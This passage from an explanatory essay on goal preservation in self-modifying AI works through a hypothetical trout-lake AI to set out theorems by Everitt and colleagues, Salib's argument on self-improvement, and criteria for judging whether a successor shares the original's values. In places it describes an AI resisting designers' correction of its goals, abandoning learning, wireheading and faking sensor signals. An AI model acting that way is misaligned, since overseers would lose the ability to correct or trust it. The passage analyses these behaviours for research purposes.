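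The hedonistic agent would make the same choice even if it correctly foresaw that the pumps would stop. Everitt and colleagues note that their result holds for this variant, because the error is in how the agent scores outcomes. A better forecast would help the ignorant agent, which already cares about the right thing but fails to see what the change will do.

The discount factor also matters, because the realistic agent's reason to refuse is the difference between 8 and 2.6, and all of that difference comes from later winters. Lowering γ from 0.9 to 0.1 would shrink it from 5.4 to about 0.07. An agent that cared only about the present winter would have no reason of this kind to protect its goal.

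### What the theorems guarantee

Everitt and colleagues prove a theorem about each of the three kinds of agent. All three theorems assume that beliefs and utility functions are "modification-independent", meaning that they depend on what the agent has done in the world and observed, but not on the record of its self-modifications.

Let u′ be the utility function that gives every history a score of 1. For a hedonistic agent, any policy that always selects u′ is optimal, whatever actions it takes in the world, because its hedonistic value after every history is 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible. An agent that has modified itself this way may come to care only about surviving to enjoy its scores, or it may be indifferent to being shut down.

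The theorem about ignorant agents concerns two policies that differ only in the successor they choose after one particular history. If all the available policies are also modification-independent, the two have the same ignorant value. An agent that maximises this value may therefore accidentally modify itself into something disastrous, such as a version with damaged circuits.

Suppose a realistic agent's initial policy π₁ maximises realistic value under its original utility function u₁. By step *t*, the agent may have replaced that policy many times and now be running πₜ. The theorem guarantees that, after any sequence of observations and the actions the agent has actually taken, πₜ picks an action with the same realistic value under u₁ as the one π₁ would have picked.

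The proof works forward one step at a time. Suppose the current policy is optimal by u₁ and could install a successor that would choose badly after some observation. The model gives every observation a nonzero probability, so the mistake would lower the expected total. An optimal policy would therefore pick a successor without the flaw, so the next policy is optimal too.

Everitt and colleagues concede that it is "nearly tautological" that realistic agents do well by u₁, since that is what they maximise. Their theorem shows that this holds for every optimal policy, however the agent breaks ties. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had earlier shown that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself, but the same is true of ignorant agents, so his result does not rule out accidents. The new theorem also means that designers do not have to add a penalty for self-modification to the utility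 function. Such a penalty could block harmless improvements such as faster code.

The theorem does not conflict with Bostrom's exceptions, because its assumptions exclude them. It assumes that self-modifications do not in themselves affect what the AI observes or its utility. The first assumption fails if Alice can read the AI's utility function and treat the AI accordingly, and the second fails if the AI has preferences about its own goals. The model also ignores the resources needed to store a utility function.

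### Does a realistic agent keep its utility function?

A realistic agent uses its current utility function to judge what its successor will do. In the model, the successor's utility function affects that judgement only through the choices it leads to, so Everitt and colleagues can treat a change of utility function as a special case of a change of policy.

In one case, the successor's utility function is the original divided by two. It gives 0.4 to a year with the pumps on and 0.1 to a year with them off, so the successor runs the pumps. The realistic agent, still scoring with its own function, values this future at 8, the same as if it made no change, so it is indifferent to installing the new function. A hedonistic agent, scoring with the new function, would value the same future at 4 and refuse. Halving every score changes no preference, so the successor still has the same values.

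The other replacement function changes more. Suppose the AI can open an old sluice gate, which would drain most of the lake and leave at most 1,000 trout. The original function scores each year after that at 0.1 or less, so the AI never opens the gate. The replacement function matches the original until the AI opens the gate. After that, it scores the surviving fish in reverse, with 0.1 for none and 0 for 1,000. A successor with this function has no reason to open the gate either, because it can score 0.8 a year with the gate shut and at most 0.1 with it open. It runs the pumps every winter, exactly as the original would. The original function again scores the two equally, at 8, so the realistic agent may install either.

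If a faulty relay sent the "open" command in the AI's name, the original would try to save the remaining trout, but its successor would try to kill them. The model cannot represent such an accident because its agents always perform the action that their policy selects. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem holds only for the actions the agent actually takes, and that a later policy may act badly after histories that should be unreachable.

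The guarantee still covers events the AI didn't cause. If a vandal opened the gate, the AI would observe it open, and since every observation has some chance of occurring, by the theorem the successor would have to respond as well as the original. The guarantee excludes only histories that include an action the AI would never choose. But if a successor would act differently from the original in those histories, its dispositions are different, and perhaps its values are too, so the realistic agent does not necessarily preserve even everything the functionalist criterion requires.

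The model also leaves out the choice the lake AI faced at the start, when the successor with the wrong goal was attractive because it had the better planner. In the model, an agent can select any policy that has a name, and its own policy is already optimal, so it never has to accept a different goal to get a more competent successor. Real designers and AIs may have to make that trade.

When a realistic agent protects its utility function, the result may not be what its designers wanted. It will resist their attempts to correct a function they specified wrongly, and if they built it to revise its function as it learned what people value, it will prefer to stop learning. Suppose the designers want the lake AI to learn from local people how to weigh frogs against trout, and after a week it gives trout nine tenths of the weight. By that function, any later shift towards frogs is a loss, so a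 realistic agent would stop the weights from changing. Everitt and colleagues expect that it might also remove its tendency to explore, because trying uncertain actions usually lowers expected utility.

### The timing objection

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals. They distinguish means-rationality, taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, choosing one's ends for good reasons. The argument for goal preservation is supposed to apply to agents with almost any final goal, so it can rely only on means-rationality.

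Southan and colleagues give the example of Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she decides to abandon the goal, and on Tuesday she declines a friend's offer of cake. She did not fail at her goal on Monday night, because nobody offered her cake then, and by Tuesday it was no longer her goal. Southan and colleagues conclude that she never failed to take a required means to a goal she had at the time. They accept that keeping a goal normally makes an agent more likely to achieve it. They claim only that an AI would not be instrumentally irrational if it abandoned its goal, and they do not predict that AIs will do so.

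Some of the philosophical literature on rationality lends some support to this view. Ferrero (2012), in *Diachronic Constraints of Practical Rationality*, observes that the usual examples of rational requirements concern attitudes held at the same time, and that it is not immediately apparent whether rationality also constrains attitudes across time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* discusses a "wide-scope" interpretation of the requirement to take the means to one's ends. Under this interpretation, people who intend an end but not the means they believe necessary can comply by intending the means, dropping the end, or giving up the belief that the means is necessary. The encyclopedia also records an objection to treating these three responses alike, since giving up the belief seems less rational than either of the others.

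Critics reply that Ronya makes her mistake on Monday. While she is deciding, she still has the goal of eating cake when someone offers it, and she can see that she will not eat Tuesday's cake unless she keeps that goal. Keeping the goal is therefore a necessary means to achieving it, and she chooses not to take that means. This choice makes her irrational whether or not she still has the goal when the cake arrives.

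Southan and colleagues answer that means-rationality usually forbids people to deprive themselves of means they will need, but not when the means is the goal itself, because the resulting failure always comes after the goal has gone. This exemption is hard to confine to changes of goal. Suppose the lake AI switches itself off in autumn, knowing that nobody else will run the pumps. That is plainly a bad way to keep trout alive, but the same exemption would cover it, because when the trout die in January the AI no longer has any goal to fail at.

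It also matters how an agent gives up its goal. Perhaps a person can stop wanting something the moment they decide against it, in which case they are never incoherent on the wide-scope interpretation. Self-modification, however, is an action that takes time. If the lake AI schedules the deletion of its goal for midnight, then until midnight it wants living trout, believes that they depend on its keeping the goal, and has arranged to lose that goal. It holds these conflicting attitudes at the same time, which is irrational even on the narrower view of rationality. Everitt and colleagues' model includes the same delay, because the policy at one step selects the policy for the next.

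Another reply is that the objection relies on scoring outcomes much as a hedonistic agent does. Judged by Ronya's Monday goal, keeping the goal leads to no missed cakes and dropping it leads to one. Southan and colleagues count zero in both cases because they ignore failures that occur after the goal is gone. Similarly, a hedonistic agent scores each step with whatever function it has at that step, and it installs "always return 1".

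The resemblance is incomplete. Southan has responded that the argument is not about hedonistic agents or what would satisfy an agent most, because dropping a goal avoids dissatisfaction but need not satisfy anything. An agent that counted only failures would therefore have no positive reason to install an easy goal if it expected to succeed at its present one. But if it expected to fail sometimes and tried to minimise its failures, it would do best to have no goals at all. Southan and colleagues can avoid that result by denying that rationality requires agents to minimise such failures. Their claim would then be about what a minimal norm permits, and we could infer little from it about what a system that maximises something would do.

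Whether the lake AI has a reason to protect its goal depends on what it maximises. If it maximises the number of trout over the coming years, as its current utility function counts them, it will protect its goal whenever dropping it would lead to fewer trout, and it needs no additional rule of rationality to do so. If it tries to do well at each moment by the goal it has at that moment, it has no such reason. Southan and colleagues are right that the general idea of taking means to ends does not settle which kind of agent it is. Everitt and colleagues make a similar point about design, warning that developers build many AI systems around reinforcement learning and that a learner that optimises its score at every step has an incentive to change how that score is calculated.

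### Would an uncertain AI refuse to improve itself?

A realistic agent in the model knows exactly what each successor will do. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib considers an AI that doesn't know this. He observes that people fear AIs more capable than themselves because such systems may have different goals and the power to pursue them at others' expense. An AI thinking about building a more capable successor should have the same fear.

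Salib argues that an AI may not avoid the danger by giving its successor a copy of its objective function, the rule by which its training rewarded it. If the rule gives an AI credit only for the paperclips it makes itself, a successor with the same rule gets credit only for its own paperclips, and the two compete for steel. He expects such self-referring goals to be the default, because rewarding a system for what others do would teach it very little.

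The other reason is that an AI may not care about its objective function at all. Training can produce a goal that only correlated with reward, which is called goal misgeneralisation. Salib describes an AI rewarded for opening chests in a training environment that always had more chests than keys. In an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key before opening the last chest. Similarly, an AI trained to make paperclips might come to value bending metal into the right shape. If it trained a successor on the same objective function, the successor might discover that casting is more efficient and come to value that instead. The successor would make more paperclips, but the first AI would consider it a failure. To pass on its real goal, the first AI would have to find that goal among billions of parameters, which nobody could do when Salib wrote.

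Salib concludes that an AI in this position should not improve itself until it has learned how to align its successor with itself. He thinks AIs will probably recognise the danger before they can improve themselves, and will be able to improve themselves before they can do so safely, which would produce a long pause. He also expects AIs to be better than humans at agreeing not to race one another. This expectation is hard to reconcile with Miller and colleagues' account, in which competition forces AIs to give up their goals little by little.

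But an AI can be unsure whether a successor would share its goal and still rationally accept the upgrade. Suppose the lake AI keeps 8,000 trout alive, a more capable successor with the same goal would keep 9,500 alive, and one with some other goal would leave 1,000. The upgrade is worth making if the chance of a shared goal is above about 82 per cent. If disease has already reduced what the present AI can achieve to 2,000 trout, a chance of 12 per cent is enough. Salib's argument is most persuasive when an AI is already doing well and a successor with other goals would be ruinous, and less persuasive when the AI is failing and has much less to lose.

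An AI can also improve without giving a new system goals of its own. The lake AI could buy faster processors, build a better model of oxygen levels or train a narrow program to count fish in sonar images. Salib grants that better hardware is a relatively low-risk improvement but warns that a large gain in speed alone might change a system's priorities. He compares such a system to an emulated human brain that runs so fast that dealing with the slow outside world becomes tedious.

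The clear-water successor serves the trout because its plans happen to suit them, and the lake AI can rely on this only as far as it can predict those plans. A much more capable successor might find ways to clear the water that the lake AI had never considered, and might treat both the trout and its predecessor as obstacles. As a successor becomes harder to predict, the original has more reason to want one that shares its goal, but it also has a greater need to check that it does. The same problem arises with formal proofs about successors.

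Salib's argument applies whether the successor is an edited version of the AI or a separate system, since the lake AI loses as many trout either way. If the result would have the wrong goals, he writes, the first AI should "neither create AI2 nor become AI2". He adds that this is a point about preserving goals, not about metaphysical identity.

Building a successor can differ in practice from self-modification. If the lake AI builds a separate successor and keeps running, it can watch what happens to the fish and perhaps shut the successor down, although a more capable successor may shut the lake AI down first. If the lake AI edits itself, there may be nobody left who wants to undo the change, since the edited system will prefer its new goal. The difference also matters to an AI whose goal refers to itself, since an edited version might count as the same "I" while a separate successor would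 be a rival. The lake AI's goal does not refer to itself, so it could accept being replaced by an unrelated system if it could trust that system with the fish.

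## Is it enough that the new system acts as the old values would direct?

The lake's owners want living trout. They may not care how a successor works internally or who built it, as long as it makes the decisions that concern for trout requires.

Stated in full, the functionalist criterion is that in every situation the successor might face, it is disposed to choose whichever of its options is best by the original's values, judged by the successor's own beliefs. Let *u* be the original's utility function, and let P(*o* | *a*) be the probability that the successor gives to outcome *o* if it takes option *a*. The successor has kept the original's values if it is disposed to choose the option with the largest value of

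Σ P(*o* | *a*) × *u*(*o*)

Only *u* comes from the original system. The successor supplies the options and the probabilities, and a new planner or world model can change both completely.

The criterion concerns dispositions, which a system can have without ever showing them, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody drops it. The successor that would try to kill the remaining trout if the sluice gate opened fails the criterion, even if the gate stays shut for a century and the successor runs the pumps faithfully all that time.

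### Wanting as a disposition to act

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker's influential theory of desire supports this criterion. In the passage that *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes, he defines desiring something as being disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. He defines believing something as being disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's others were true.

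Suppose a faulty oxygen sensor leads the lake AI to believe that the pumps are only chilling the water, so it turns them off. By Stalnaker's definition, it still wants living trout, because turning off the pumps would help the trout if its beliefs were true.

Other philosophers add dispositions to form further mental states or to have conscious experiences. Stalnaker's definition mentions only action, which makes it easier to apply to a machine, since nobody has to find out whether the lake AI feels anything when trout die. But he defines belief and desire in terms of each other, so an observer cannot infer either from an action without knowing the other.

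Interpretationists try to work out an agent's beliefs and desires together, by finding the ones that make best sense of what it does. In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagines someone who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and has to deduce what Karl believes, desires and means. Lewis uses this imagined interpreter to ask how the physical facts determine the facts about Karl's mind, not how anyone could deduce them in practice.

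Lewis proposes several principles to guide the interpreter. Under his Rationalization Principle, Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for his behaviour, so that his actions have the highest expected utility of those open to him. Under his Principle of Charity, the interpreter should represent Karl as believing and desiring what he ought to, roughly what the interpreter would have believed and desired in Karl's place. Lewis makes allowances for upbringing, since Karl may, for instance, have learned to like raw eel.

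Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, apply interpretationism to language models. They ask how a model can invent a new name and use it to refer to a new thing, which no photocopier or printing press does. An interpretationist can explain this by attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to the model, if doing so efficiently predicts its behaviour, including how it would behave in circumstances that never arise. As Lederman and Mahowald describe the view, no particular internal state has to correspond to each attitude. *AI Wellbeing* considers language agents, which combine a language model with components for memory and planning. It concludes that almost all the theories of belief and desire it surveys suggest that these agents can have both.

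### The same values in different machinery

The main advantage of the functionalist criterion is that a system built on entirely different principles can meet it. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong suggests an informal test for whether a system has goals, based on whether it achieves similar outcomes from very different starting positions. If an agent ends up making ice cream in any circumstances, ice cream is presumably one of its goals. The test doesn't require examining the system's internals, and Armstrong is willing to treat committees and corporations as agents too, if they act like agents.

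He also distinguishes prescriptive utility functions, which designers write into a program, from descriptive ones, which summarise preferences an agent already has. The original lake AI had its goal written in a file. Successor B has only a descriptive utility function, because its network contains no explicit statement of a goal. But B still makes the choice the old goal requires, whether it finds the lake warm, frozen or full of pike, and under the functionalist criterion that is enough for the old values to count as preserved.

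An engineer can therefore compare the values of two systems that have no matching parts. People judge each other's values in much the same way. Two anglers can both care about the trout in a lake, and nobody thinks this requires their brains to be wired alike.

### When two utility functions express the same values

Utility has no natural unit or zero point, so two systems can score every outcome differently and still have the same values. If *v* = *k* × *u* + *c*, where *k* is any positive number and *c* is any number, then the expected value of *v* for any gamble is *k* times the expected value of *u*, plus *c*, so *u* and *v* rank all gambles the same way. Conversely, two utility functions that rank all gambles the same way can differ only in unit and zero point, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. This is why a realistic agent was indifferent to halving its utility function.

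An engineer can use this freedom to compare two systems. She sets the utility of no trout at 0 and the utility of 10,000 trout at 1. Then she offers each system a choice between 5,000 trout for certain and a gamble that yields either 10,000 or none, and finds the chance of winning at which the system is indifferent. That chance is the system's utility for 5,000 trout. It is 50 per cent for the original system, which values trout by count, and 25 per cent for a system that values the square of the count. If two systems give the same answer for every outcome, they rank all gambles the same way and have the same values under the functionalist criterion.

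An engineer could say that a successor will give up twice as many frogs as the original would to save one trout. It would be meaningless to say that the successor cares twice as much about trout, because the two systems have no common unit for how much they care.

This method assumes that the engineer knows what each system believes about the odds. Suppose a successor is indifferent when she tells it that the chance of winning is 25 per cent. Its values may have changed, so that it now values the square of the count. Or only its reasoning may have changed, so that it still values trout by simple count but treats every probability it hears as the square root of that probability, turning 25 per cent into 50. Both explanations fit all its choices between a guaranteed number of trout and a gamble that yields either a fixed number of trout or none. She could tell them apart with more complicated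 gambles, because the distorted probabilities do not add up to one, but more observations do not always help.

### Separating a goal from the reasoning that serves it

A successor with new machinery will usually behave differently from the original even if it has the same values, because it knows and can do more. One winter the new lake system stops the pumps and uses its power budget to clear snow from the ice. It may have learned that light under the ice lets algae produce oxygen, or it may have stopped caring about trout. The owners can apply the functionalist criterion only if they can separate the system's goal from its reasoning.

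In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that behaviour alone does not determine this split. They wrote about inferring human preferences, but their mathematics applies to any agent. They describe an agent as a reward function *R*, which scores each action in each state, and a planner *p*, which turns a reward function into a policy. They assume an observer who knows the environment perfectly and knows the agent's policy π, which is what the agent will do in every state. A planner and a reward function fit the policy if *p*(*R*) = π.

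Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. To prove it, they take the planner that ignores the reward function and always produces that policy. Everitt and colleagues had noted that any policy is optimal for some utility function, but if the observer allows for irrational planners, any policy is compatible with every utility function.

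Suppose an AI runs a lake's pumps whenever oxygen is low. The pumps raise the number of trout that survive the winter from 2,000 to 8,000. Here are four explanations of this policy.

| Planner | Goal | Why it runs the pumps |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best action by its goal | As many trout as possible | 8,000 is better than 2,000 |
| Picks the worst action by its goal | As few trout as possible | 8,000 is worse than 2,000 |
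| Acts the same way whatever its goal | None | Habit |
| Picks the best action by its goal | Running the pumps whenever oxygen is low | Running them is the goal |

If an observer could assume that the AI always chose optimally, watching it in enough different environments would narrow down its goal. Without that assumption, more environments may not help. In any environment, a planner that picks the worst action for the reversed goal behaves exactly like one that picks the best action for the original goal.

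The owners have reason to care which explanation is true because a self-modifying AI may keep its goal and replace its planner. Until it does, an AI that reverses itself twice protects the trout as well as one that never does. Suppose the new planner always picks the best action and notices two options the old one missed: restoring a spawning stream, which would leave 9,500 trout, and opening the sluice gate, which would leave at most 1,000. The planner restores the stream if the goal is as many trout as possible and opens the gate if the goal is as few as possible. If there is no goal, it has no reason to do anything, and if the goal is running the pumps, it keeps running them and ignores the stream.

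An engineer who guesses wrong can therefore do a lot of damage. Armstrong and Mindermann measure this damage by regret, the difference between the score a policy earns under a reward function and the best score available. They use an earlier theorem to show that if an engineer knows nothing about the true reward function, any policy she follows will have at least half the worst possible regret under some reward function. She would have no better guarantee if she inferred the lake AI's goal from its behaviour, without assuming anything about its planner, and built a successor to pursue that goal.

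### Why simplicity does not settle it

The planner that always picks the worst action seems far-fetched, and a scientist would normally reject it in favour of a simpler explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann test this reasoning using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something.

Applying a planner to a goal generates a policy, so a program that describes a planner and goal fitting a policy cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for that policy. A few extra lines turn the shortest program into a description of a planner that ignores its goal and follows the policy out of habit. This description is therefore always close to the simplest explanation. Putting a minus sign in front of both the true planner and the true goal describes a planner that picks the worst action for the opposite goal. This adds very little length,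 so simplicity barely distinguishes a goal from its opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the true explanation of human behavior is considerably more complicated than the behavior itself. It would have to include every systematic bias in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and a full account would have to explain why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree, across cultures and within them, about which choices are irrational.

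An engineered system might be different. If the shortest way to describe the lake AI's policy is "maximise the trout count with this planner", then the true explanation is about as simple as any other. If its reversal took ten more bits to describe, someone who halved an explanation's probability for every extra bit would favour the true explanation by about a thousand to one. But such small differences depend on the programming language. A language with a short command for finding the lowest score and a long one for finding the highest could make the reversal shorter. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that they assume a "reasonable" language, and that what makes a language reasonable is an open problem.

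### Assumptions about goals and rationality

People often agree about one another's goals and mistakes. From this, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions, beyond a preference for simplicity, that they did not learn from observation. They call these "normative assumptions" because the assumptions concern which goals are likely and what counts as approximately rational behaviour.

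Lewis's principles are assumptions of this kind. The Rationalization Principle rules out a planner that always picks the worst action, but it allows an AI whose goal is to run the pumps whenever oxygen is low, since everything that AI does is rational given its goal. Charity might rule this out, because few people value running pumps for its own sake. But charity is a risky assumption to make about a machine that has rewritten itself. Lewis supposes that Karl and his interpreter share, at least roughly, a system of basic values that explains the desires of both. An AI may share no basic values with its owners, and owners who love trout and interpret it charitably are likely to conclude that it loves trout too. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson's *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory* makes a similar point about people, that three charitable interpreters with different desires, beliefs and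 evidence will interpret the same person in three different ways.

Assuming too much rationality can also mislead an observer. A successor whose planner looks only a week ahead may leave the pumps off when the harm would come a month later. An observer who assumed that the successor planned perfectly would conclude that it did not care how many trout were alive next month, when it had failed to look that far ahead.

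Hattiangadi and Stefánsson discuss using decision theory to deduce an agent's beliefs and desires together. The method relies on theorems which show that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain conditions, an interpreter can deduce probabilities and utilities that represent them. They argue that the method either leaves more than one interpretation open, does not apply to ordinary agents, or needs information that the interpreter cannot have. An AI designed to maximise expected utility might meet the conditions better than an ordinary person does. But the interpreter would still have to know its preferences, and a preference is already a mental state with content. When the lake AI sends a signal down a wire, the physical facts about the signal do not show whether it was choosing oxygen over still water or noise over quiet.

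In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis called his original statement of the problem "unduly individualistic" because it asked about Karl alone. That would be the right question if Karl were a unique being, but there are others of his kind. A system that has redesigned itself may be unique, in which case its interpreter cannot learn about it from similar systems.

### Looking inside, and changing the circumstances

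Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem concerns an observer who knows only what an agent does. Lewis's interpreter knows much more, including the state of every part of Karl's body and how the parts causally depend on one another, so the theorem does not directly refute Lewis's theory. Elliott's *Radical Misinterpretation* defends the theory and argues that several common objections rest on misunderstandings of it.

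A planner can take any goal as its input, but ordinary behaviour shows only what it does with one. Internal access lets an engineer test it with others. If the lake AI stores its goal in a separate file that its planner reads, she can replace "trout" with "carp" in that file and run the AI in a simulation. A planner that picks the best action for its goal will fill the lake with carp, one that picks the worst will get rid of them, and a system that acts from habit will behave as before. If the planner picks the best action, she can narrow down the original goal by watching the AI in varied conditions, such as a lake where running the pumps harms the trout.

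Successor B has no file to edit. Researchers often study networks like B with probes, small classifiers trained to detect a property from a network's internal activity. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that such methods are too fragile to establish what a language model believes or desires. They discuss a probe for truth that worked on affirmative statements but failed on negated ones. They also worry that a probe for truth might instead detect something that usually accompanies truth, such as what experts widely believe. Similarly, a probe that seemed to find "good for trout" in B might be detecting high oxygen levels. Friedman and Duede want researchers to combine internal methods with demanding tests of behaviour in many contexts.

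If two systems that would make the same choice in every situation can have different values because of their internal structure, then values are not just dispositions to choose. A functionalist can still count what a system would do if someone replaced its planner as one of its dispositions. This broader account seems sensible for a self-modifying AI, which may well replace its planner.

Engineers can also test a system by changing its beliefs, for example by convincing the lake AI that the pumps are leaking poison. If it cares about trout, it will turn the pumps off, but if it has a simple habit of responding to low oxygen, it will leave them on. This test can't expose a reversed planner with a reversed goal, which would also turn the pumps off. It also wouldn't help an observer who already knew the whole policy, since the policy includes what the AI does after hearing about poison. A more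 elaborate habit could include turning the pumps off in response to that news.

In practice, however, engineers never know the whole policy, and machines have limited memory. Forty sensors with ten possible readings each have 10⁴⁰ combinations, far too many for a computer to store a response to each. If the AI responds well to combinations that nobody anticipated, it must be working out its responses. It could be following a compact rule that contains no goal, but a goal becomes more plausible as the AI solves more varied problems in the trout's favour.

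### Situations that nobody has tested

Even if the engineer can separate goals from reasoning, she can test only some of the situations that a successor might face. Suppose she picks 1,000 at random from the lake's ordinary operation, and the successor chooses as the old values direct in all of them. A successor that chose wrongly in more than about 0.3 per cent of such situations would have less than a 5 per cent chance of passing every test. But a system that makes a decision every ten minutes makes about 52,600 a year, and at an error rate of 0.3 per cent, nearly 160 of those would be wrong.

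The estimate also applies only to situations like the ones she tested, and a more capable successor will create others. Consider a successor that values the number of trout echoes on the sonar. As long as only trout can produce these echoes, it makes the same choices as the original. Then it learns how to feed false signals to the sonar. It can now keep 9,500 trout alive, or turn off the pumps and generate a million echoes, and it prefers the echoes. Under the functionalist criterion it never had the original's values, because it was always disposed to fake the echoes if it could. No test limited to what it could do before it learned to fake them would have revealed this disposition.

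Testers can simulate abilities that a system does not yet have, but only those they think of, and a successor that plans better than they do may find options they missed. Testers also need to vary the stakes. Friedman and Duede illustrate this with the difference between believing a claim and merely accepting it, which means treating it as settled for the purpose of acting. Someone who only accepts a claim may stop relying on it when the stakes change, whereas a belief should be stable. Similarly, a successor might act on the trout goal while little depends on it and drop it when a large gain is available elsewhere.

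It is unclear what the old values direct for some new options. A successor might be able to store a million frozen trout embryos, an option the original never considered. Whether the embryos count as living native trout may depend on what the original's goal was about, and its past choices may not settle that.

### Verdicts on the lake successors

Successors B and C have the lake AI's values under the functionalist criterion, and A and D do not. B passes because it is disposed to make every choice that the old goal requires, although it has no goal text. C passes for the same reason. Its builders had never heard of the lake AI, but history is irrelevant under this criterion.

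A fails because its planner scores plans by some other measure. A will choose a plan that leaves fewer trout, even by its own forecasts, if that plan scores better on the measure. A's goal sentence does not help it, because A does not use it. A's behaviour also differs from the original's, but this alone would not be enough to fail it, because a successor with better information would behave differently too.

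D's failure might take years to show. As long as anglers pay most to catch native trout, the system that maximises fishing revenue will look after the trout. If anglers began to pay more for pike, it would stock the lake with pike, which eat trout. It already has this disposition, so it fails the criterion even while the trout are thriving. The clear-water successor also fails, because it would kill every trout if that made the water clearer.

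## Is it enough that the new system represents the same goal?

Successor B passes the functionalist test even if nothing inside it represents trout. Some people would say that a system can't value trout unless it represents them, however well it looks after them. On this view, values depend on what a system aims at, and two systems that act alike could aim at different things.

This view leads to the content criterion, under which values count as preserved if the successor's goal representations are about the same things as the original's and rank those things the same way. A goal representation is an internal state that stands for an outcome and that the system uses to choose what to do. It could be a sentence in a file or a pattern of activity in a network.

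An engineer could check whether the successor has the same symbols as the original, whether those symbols refer to the same things, and whether they steer the successor's choices.

### Symbols, reference and steering

The symbols are the easiest to check, because the engineer only has to compare two files. But a successor can keep the goal without keeping the symbols. If someone translated the lake AI's goal sentence into French and gave the AI a planner that read French, the AI would have the same goal as before.

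A successor can also lose the goal while keeping the symbols. This happens in Successor A because its planner ignores the stored sentence. A language model might similarly keep a description of its character that no longer governs its behavior.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About the Mind* describes an example by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, in which Otto, a man with early Alzheimer's disease, writes useful facts in a notebook. When he wants to see an exhibition, he looks up the museum's address and sets off for 53rd Street. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook entry is one of Otto's beliefs, because it does the same job as a belief stored in someone else's brain. By the same reasoning, the entry would stop being his belief if he never opened the notebook again, even though the words would still be there. A's goal file is like that unopened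 notebook, because A no longer consults it.

Critics object that ink on paper means something only because people interpret it, so the notebook can't contain a real belief. If they are right, the lake AI's file was never itself a goal, and the AI's goal was whatever state its planner entered when it read the file. A still fails, because its planner never enters that state.

The representation must also steer the system towards the outcome it represents. A planner that read the trout sentence and always picked the plan with the fewest trout would depend completely on the sentence but would not value trout.

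This requirement is still weaker than the functionalist criterion. Suppose a successor scores every plan by how many living trout it predicts will result, but a fault makes it pick one of the three best plans at random. It often passes over the best one, so it isn't disposed to choose as the old values direct. But it represents the old goal and uses it in every decision. Under the content criterion, it has kept its values and has a faulty planner, much as a smoker can want to be healthy and still light a cigarette.

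### When the goal's terms disappear

Reference is harder to check, especially after the AI's world model changes. Suppose the lake AI's old model contains a list of fish, each with a species label, and the AI's goal is to maximise the number of entries labelled "native trout". The new model describes the lake as flows of biomass and frequencies of genes, and has no list of fish. If the goal is still defined by entries in the list, every plan scores zero, and the AI has no reason to prefer one to another.

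An AI could also respond by keeping its old picture of the world. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article on an AI alignment reference site, describes a hypothetical AI built to make as much diamond as possible. Its programmers know about atoms but not what atoms are made of. In the AI's world model, the number 6 stands for a carbon atom, and diamond is any 6 bound to four other 6s. The AI can consider only hypotheses in which atoms are the basic constituents of the world.

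Then the AI's instruments detect the effects of nuclear and quantum physics. The simplest explanation it can consider is that a huge computer, built from indivisible atoms, is simulating quantum physics and sending the results to the AI's webcam. The AI then tries to make diamond in the world outside this imaginary computer. In effect, it cares only about carbon atoms that have no parts, which don't exist in the real world.

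People would expect a sensible agent to conclude that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons and its electrons, and to go on making diamonds. Arbital calls this step "utility rebinding" and reports having no candidate formula for it. The problem could arise long before an AI discovers new physics, since it might find a more efficient way to represent diamonds.

A commenter on the Arbital article objects that the problem comes from the toy example, in which programmers write the goal directly into a fixed model of the world. An AI that had learned from experience what a word referred to could reuse the same learning process after its model of physics changed. The objection is reasonable for systems that learn their concepts, as current language models do. But relearning a word produces the same goal only if the new concept refers to the same things as the old one, so the engineer still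 needs a way to compare them.

### Translating a goal from one model to another

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (De Blanc, 2011) proposes a method for translating goals between simple models. An agent wouldn't need this translation if its goal were defined entirely by its sensor readings, which keep the same format when its model changes. De Blanc rejects this option because the people who build an agent want it to change the world, and sensor readings are only a proxy for that. A lake AI with such a goal might fake sonar echoes.

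In de Blanc's models, the world is in one of a finite number of hidden states. When the agent acts, the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state. The new state determines the probability of each sensor reading.

The agent has a utility function U₀ for the states of its old model and needs one for the states of its new model. De Blanc's solution is a probabilistic map, φ, from new states to old ones. For each new state *s*, it gives the probability φ(*r* | *s*) that *s* corresponds to the old state *r*. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states it might correspond to:

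U₁(*s*) = Σ φ(*r* | *s*) × U₀(*r*)

To find a good map, de Blanc also looks for a second one, φ⁻¹, that goes from old states to new ones. The two maps should allow each model to simulate the other. To predict the result of an action, the agent could translate its current state from the new model into the old one, work out there what the action would do, and translate the result back. The answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. If T₀ and T₁ are the tables of probabilities that the old and new models give for the results of an action, then for every action

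φ⁻¹ T₀ φ ≈ T₁  and  φ T₁ φ⁻¹ ≈ T₀

The translated models should also predict similar sensor readings. De Blanc quantifies each mismatch with Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and chooses the pair of maps with the smallest total divergence.

### The corridor with an extra place

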